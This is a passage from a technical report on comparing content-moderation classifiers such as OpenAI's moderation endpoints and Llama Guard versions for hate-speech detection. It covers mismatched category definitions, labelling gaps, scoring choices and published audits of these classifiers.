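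One text in Hugging Face's copy describes a man slashing someone's face with a knife during an argument. It has no violence label, presumably because it doesn't promote or glorify the attack. OpenAI's current definition covers content that depicts violence, so a current model that correctly flags this text under that definition is still marked wrong. Another text, about stitching wounds mostly without anaesthetic, has no harm label. Llama Guard 2 could reasonably flag it under Specialized Advice, which covers content that presents dangerous activities as safe, but that would count as a false alarm.

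The hate labels have aged better than the violence labels, though they can still be unfair to Llama Guard on insults about serious disease.

Many labels are also missing. OpenAI explains in the repository that a missing label means it doesn't know the answer, not that the text is harmless. Some texts have labels for self-harm and violence but none for hate. A researcher who fills the gaps with zeros would count a correct hate flag on one of those texts as an error. A researcher who drops those texts would test on a smaller set, and the two researchers' hate scores wouldn't match even for the same model.

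Researchers also score the dataset in different ways. One entry, a call to stab disabled people, is labeled positive for hate, hate/threatening and violence, and zero for the other five categories.

- Inan and colleagues count it once, as unsafe. So does *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on a family of safety classifiers from Google, which predicts each harm under OpenAI's original definitions and then combines the results.
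- In *AEGIS*, texts with several labels appear once under each label in the comparison of categories. This text would therefore appear three times, and for Llama Guard 1 all three would fall under Violence and Hate.
- *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats each pair of a text and a label as a separate test item. The same sentence would become eight items, three positive and five negative.
- *BELLS-O* (2026) draws on this dataset and several others, maps the texts to its own categories and keeps only those that a person has confirmed. It also excludes borderline content, which should make its test easier.

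Scoring each text on eight separate labels adds many easy negatives, such as marking a text as not about self-harm or sex. Each of these counts as a correct answer, so a classifier's accuracy will look higher than it would with a single safe-or-unsafe label. Using the same dataset therefore isn't enough to make scores from two of these papers comparable.

Newer models may also have been trained on the test data. The texts and their labels have been public since August 2022, and developers of later models may have collected them with other web data. OpenAI says it trained its current moderation model partly on public internet data, but doesn't say whether it removed this dataset first. If it didn't, the newer model may have had an advantage over the 2022 model, which would make flat hate scores less impressive.

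OpenAI's test texts, some taken from web pages and others generated with a model, don't look much like chatbot conversations. *ShieldGemma* had to present each one as a chatbot's reply to an empty message. Llama Guard's definition of hate is about responses, so the model might score a forum post differently depending on whether the prompt presents it as a user's message or a chatbot's reply. Two tests of the same Llama Guard version can produce different scores for that reason alone.

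## How can versions be tested on equal terms, and what have such tests found?

A fair test of two versions gives both the same messages and scores their answers by the same rule. Giving them the same messages is easy if both models are still available. Finding a common scoring rule is harder, because the versions may put the same message in different categories or differ on whether it counts as harmful at all. There are four ways to deal with this, and none works for every question.

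### Compare only safe and unsafe

A developer can run the same 1,000 messages through Llama Guard 1 and Llama Guard 3, present each message in the same role (user's message or chatbot's reply), and record only whether each model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". This ignores the categories, so it doesn't matter that hate is O1 in Llama Guard 1 and S10 in Llama Guard 3.

The messages the models disagree on are the most informative. Suppose both models flag 150 messages, Llama Guard 1 alone flags another 30, and Llama Guard 3 alone flags another 50. If the models were equally likely to flag a message, those 80 disagreements should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the newer model probably does flag more. If the same totals, 180 and 200, had come from two different samples of 1,000 messages each, the gap could easily be due to chance.

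This doesn't show why the newer model flags more. Llama Guard 3 has categories for privacy, defamation and elections that Llama Guard 1 lacks, so many of the 50 extra messages it flags may have nothing to do with hate. Testing only on hateful and harmless messages largely solves that problem, but someone then has to decide which messages are hateful, and under which definition. The method also counts a model as correct when it labels a racist insult a violent crime.

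With OpenAI's models, the comparison is now possible only for someone who saved results from text-moderation-007 before it was retired.

### Merge the new categories back together

A second approach is to rebuild the old category from the new ones. To approximate O1 with Llama Guard 2, a developer counts every message labeled S1 (violent crimes), S9 (hate) or both. If 100 messages are labeled S1 and 60 are labeled S9, including 20 with both labels, the merged count is 140 because those 20 are counted only once.

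The main difficulty is S2, which covers threats and non-violent hate crimes along with fraud and theft. Leaving S2 out of the merged count misses some of what O1 might have covered, while including it adds a lot that O1 never covered. Reporting both counts gives a rough range.

Merging takes little work because it uses old logs, and no one has to reread the messages. The logs must include every code for each message, since a developer who saved only the first code can't tell which S1 messages were also S9. Merging also produces a continuous series only for violence and hate together, which is little help in finding out whether racist abuse rose.

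It can't correct for OpenAI's addition of a harassment category in 2023 either. The first endpoint had no category for a message like "You're a worthless idiot", so there is no earlier harassment count to reconstruct.

### Label a bridge sample

A bridge sample is one set of messages that people label under both the old and the new definition. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how much of a change in the count of hateful messages comes from the definition alone.

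The numbers in this example are invented. A platform takes 200 messages that Llama Guard 1 correctly put in its merged category. Annotators then relabel them under Llama Guard 2's definition of hate.

| Content | Under O1 | Under S9, if hateful threats count | Under S9, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence without a protected group | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Demeaning speech about a protected group | 60 | 60 | 60 |
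| Hateful threats | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **80** | **60** |

Hateful threats like "Kill all [GROUP]" belong under violent crimes and may or may not also count as hate. The reported hate count therefore falls by 60% or 70%, although the messages are the same.

The platform can use this result to convert its old log to the new definition. If 30% to 40% of O1 flags are hate under that definition, 1,000 O1 flags from last March would contain about 300 to 400 hateful messages. A random sample of 200 has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, which widens the range to about 240 to 470. A real sample would also need a row for false alarms, because in Meta's test a third of the prompts that Llama Guard 1 flagged for this category didn't belong in it.

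The conversion rate depends on the mix of content. If a football tournament leads to a surge in racist abuse, hate might make up 70% of that month's O1 flags, and using a rate of 40% would miss much of the increase.

A sample of old flags also leaves out any hate that the old model missed. If Llama Guard 2 catches caste abuse that Llama Guard 1 labelled safe, the bridge sample won't include it. To find such cases, the platform would have to label some unflagged messages too, and it might need thousands of them because hate is so rare in most traffic.

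The same sample can show how much of a drop in the hate count comes from the new definition and how much from the model. Suppose annotators put 80 of the 200 messages in S9, but Llama Guard 2 gives that code to only 65. The count has fallen by 135, with 120 due to the new definition and 15 due to the model departing from it. The platform could then run the model again with hate as the only category in the prompt and try lower thresholds. That would show how many of the 15 it can recover without adding many false alarms.

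This is the most informative of the four methods, and it takes the most work. Two annotators who each label 200 messages under two definitions make 800 judgements, and they will disagree on some.

### Give the later model the earlier definition

Llama Guard reads its categories from the prompt, so a developer can give Llama Guard 3 the six categories of Llama Guard 1 and run both models on the same messages. If Llama Guard 3 follows the old text, both models apply the same definition of hate, and any difference in their results comes from the model or the threshold.

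The developer should replace the whole list of categories. If they only add O1 to the current list, violence will fit both O1 and S1, and the model may choose either. They should also publish the exact text of O1 they used, because Meta has published two versions.

Giving an older model a newer definition is less promising. A developer can give Llama Guard 1 the S9 definition, but Meta trained it on labels that didn't separate hate from violence. OpenAI's endpoint doesn't accept definitions. A developer could give both of OpenAI's definitions to gpt-oss-safeguard, but the result would show how that model applies them, not how the endpoint changed.

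The method depends on the model following the text it is given. The main published evidence on whether Llama Guard does this is a test by Inan and colleagues on OpenAI's 2022 dataset. The first version's AUPRC rose from 0.837 to 0.847 when the prompt included OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when it also included examples. OpenAI's endpoint, which was trained for that policy, scored 0.856, so Llama Guard outscored it only with the examples.

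The examples account for 0.025 of the 0.035 total gain. They included "hard negatives", safe texts that a model could easily mistake for harmful ones. The examples may have taught the model what OpenAI's test texts look like as much as which texts OpenAI counts as harmful, so the gain doesn't prove that the model adopted the new definitions.

Performance was lower when Inan and colleagues scored each category separately, because a correct "unsafe" verdict counted as an error if it was for the wrong category. The examples narrowed the gap on this measure too. But a model can get much better at telling harmful text from harmless text without learning OpenAI's distinction between hate and violence.

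Further training is another way to adapt the model. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, which has its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard did about as well with 20% of the training data as the plain Llama 2 model did with all of it, so learning one taxonomy evidently didn't stop it from learning another. But fine-tuning is unsuitable for comparing versions, because the fine-tuned model is no longer the one Meta released.

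### Do classifiers follow an edited definition?

A more direct test is to change one line of the definition and keep everything else the same. Neither Meta nor OpenAI lists age as a protected characteristic, so a developer could add it to Llama Guard 3's hate definition and compare the model's answers before and after.

| Message | Before | After, if the model follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Old people are a waste of food." | Safe | Unsafe |
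| "[GROUP] are thieving scum." | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Old people often enjoy gardening." | Safe | Safe |

If the first message was labeled safe and keeps that label, the model is probably still using the list it was trained on. If the third message's label changes to unsafe, the model is reacting to the mention of old people, not to the definition. A few dozen messages of each kind would be enough to reveal a serious problem. Developers should run a check like this before relying on a later model to apply an earlier definition.

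Recent research treats this as a skill a model has to learn. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes two ways a model with a fixed taxonomy can fail. It may block an image whenever it detects a sign of risk, even if the current policy allows that image, or it may pass anything that looks harmless by a coarse general rule.

The proposed remedy is to train on matched pairs, in which the model sees the same image under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. Training pushes the "unsafe" score higher under the policy that blocks. Normal training can reward a model for learning that certain images are bad, but in a matched pair only the policy determines the right answer. The researchers also shuffle the order and labels of the policies so that the model can't rely on a category's position. Meta similarly shuffled Llama Guard 1's category numbers and, for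 Llama Guard 2, rewrote the policy to reverse labels.

*SingGuard* (2026) takes a related approach for text and images. Its default taxonomy has 8 main areas, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk, but users can narrow, expand or add rules when running the model. Some of its training examples have labels that change with the policy.

*DynaGuard* (2025) includes rules that have nothing to do with harm. One of its 5,000 rules, for example, is to mention a particular award when a customer asks about reliability. A model can't apply that rule from a general sense of what is harmful, so it has to use the text. Hate is a harder case in one respect, because a model has already learned a strong sense of the word in training and may apply that instead of the written definition.

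*Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on software that checks the actions of AI agents, has the design closest to a version test. The researchers freeze one trained model, edit its rules, categories or policy structure, and compare paired answers. Since the model's weights don't change, a difference between the answers must come from the edit. A developer could do the same with one copy of Llama Guard 3 and two definitions of hate.

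This work doesn't settle how well Llama Guard follows an edited definition of hate, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a classifier will follow such a definition just because its prompt can include one.

### What have independent tests found?

Few independent tests run two versions of the same family on the same hate data. The clearest example is *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated an earlier study of hate speech detectors and added OpenAI's newer model. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services, and Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, but each of these larger tests included only one generation of OpenAI's models. None of the three tests included Llama Guard.

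| | Becker and colleagues | Hartmann and colleagues | Fasching and Lelkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | text-moderation and omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | The service as it was from March to August 2024 | omni-moderation-latest |
| Main test data | About 7,800 texts written by language models | About 105,000 texts from four public datasets | More than 1.3 million sentences built from templates |
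| Threshold | The one with the highest F1 for each model | Accuracy at one threshold, and a measure that covers all of them | OpenAI's own flags, and the scores |
| Two OpenAI versions? | Yes | No | No |

Becker and colleagues tested OpenAI's older and newer models on the same human-labelled texts and found an F1 of 0.838 for both. The newer model had a precision of 0.823 and a recall of 0.854. The older model's figures seem to be in the wrong columns, because its stated precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.846. Rearranging them to fit the F1 gives a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.844. If that is right, the newer model caught about one more of every hundred hateful texts, with slightly more false alarms.

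This design rules out two explanations for a difference in results. One is a change in what counts as hate, since both models had to match the same human labels and OpenAI's definition barely changed between them. The other is that one model's scores ran higher or lower, since each model used its best threshold. That leaves the model itself, and replacing it made almost no difference here. OpenAI changed the base model and the training data together, so in principle one change could have improved the results and the other worsened them.

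The finding agrees with the flat hate scores in OpenAI's own tables. The texts concern 34 identity groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender and disability, so they don't test how the models distinguish hate from harassment of unprotected groups.

Choosing the best threshold for each model makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the large change that developers could see if they upgraded and kept their old threshold. The original HateBench study at one stage counted any text-moderation score above 0.055 as hate, while Becker and colleagues chose a much higher threshold for that model. They also found that the newer model's F1 drops quite steeply on either side of its best threshold.

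Becker and colleagues name the exact snapshot of the newer model but call the older one just text-moderation, so it isn't certain which older snapshot the comparison used. The original study's precision and recall for text-moderation imply an F1 of about 0.85, while the replication got 0.838 at its best threshold. On the same scores and labels, the best threshold would give an F1 at least as high as any other. The two studies may therefore have used different snapshots, although a coarse threshold search could also explain a gap this small.

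The results varied far more with the source of the text than with the version. Both models had an F1 of 0.94 on texts by GPT-3.5 and about 0.61 on texts by OPT, an older model from Meta. Some of that gap arises because about 72% of the labelled GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 27% of the OPT texts.

Becker and colleagues also generated a new set of almost 11,000 texts, on which omni-moderation did best. This result is weaker evidence because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the texts. On the original set, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels 13.6% of the time, mostly by calling harmless texts hateful. The researchers suggest that omni-moderation may have done well partly because it and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI.

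Two versions can get the same score while flagging different messages. If each catches 80 of 100 hateful messages, they could disagree on as many as 40 of them. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* found a similar pattern when it gave general-purpose language models several definitions of hate. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the errors on individual texts differed substantially. Some errors persisted under every definition, which suggests that they came from the models and not the wording. A version test should therefore report how many answers changed as well as each version's score.

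Hartmann and colleagues tested one OpenAI moderation model on four datasets. They ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. Both rounds came before omni-moderation, so they probably tested text-moderation-007.

| Dataset | Hate missed | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 25.6% | 17.1% | 78.6% | 86.9% |
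| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 8.9% | 41.1% | 78.0% | 87.3% |
| SBIC (implicit) | 53.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 81.1% |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. On SBIC, OpenAI's model did this about 81% of the time but still missed more than half of the hateful texts. Many of the missed texts must have scored above most harmless ones but below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

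Lowering the threshold would have worsened the results on HateXplain, where the model already flagged 41% of the texts that weren't labelled hateful. No single threshold suits both datasets, which differ in their texts and in the definitions behind their labels. Hartmann and colleagues handled the mismatch by choosing the OpenAI categories that best fit each dataset and taking the highest score among them. This is practical, but it can't separate a model's errors from differences in definition.

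The audit's results for its fourth dataset, ToxiGen, appear to contain a mistake. The paper reports that OpenAI's model had an accuracy of 70.3%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2%. On a balanced dataset, the first two figures imply that the model missed about 54% of the hate, not 33%.

The researchers also read a sample of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen, which helps separate the model's mistakes from mistakes in the labels. They judged that about 10% of the OpenAI model's supposed false alarms were hateful and that 12% of its supposed misses were not. They were unsure about another 13% of the false alarms and 18% of the misses. That much uncertainty about the labels could easily hide a small difference between two versions.

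Fasching and Lelkes built sentences from interchangeable parts, including a quantifier ("All" or "Some"), a group, a hostile phrase and sometimes a call to action. They put each of 125 groups into the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so a difference in average score between groups could come only from the group's name and how it interacts with the phrases.

OpenAI's model gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417. Mistral's moderation service gave them 0.970 and 0.943. Fasching and Lelkes treat such gaps as inconsistent protection, but part of OpenAI's gap may reflect its definition of hate, which lists religion but not political ideology as a protected characteristic. If the figure is the hate score alone, the definition requires a lower score for "woke people", and the rest of the hostility should appear under harassment.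 Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models in their test no definition of hate, so the results can't show which disagreements a shared definition would remove.

OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which its model flags a sentence as hate, but the test provides an estimate. The flags appeared to switch on at 0.40, whichever group the sentence named. A researcher who uses a cutoff of 0.5 is therefore probably applying a narrower definition of hate than OpenAI does.

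The templates would also suit a comparison of Llama Guard versions. They cover groups defined by religion, which is on every version's list, and groups defined by age or occupation, which the closed list in Llama Guard 2 leaves out. If Llama Guard 2 flagged fewer insults about old people than Llama Guard 1 but just as many about Muslims, the narrower definition would be a likely cause. If flags fell equally for both groups, the model or its threshold would be a better explanation.
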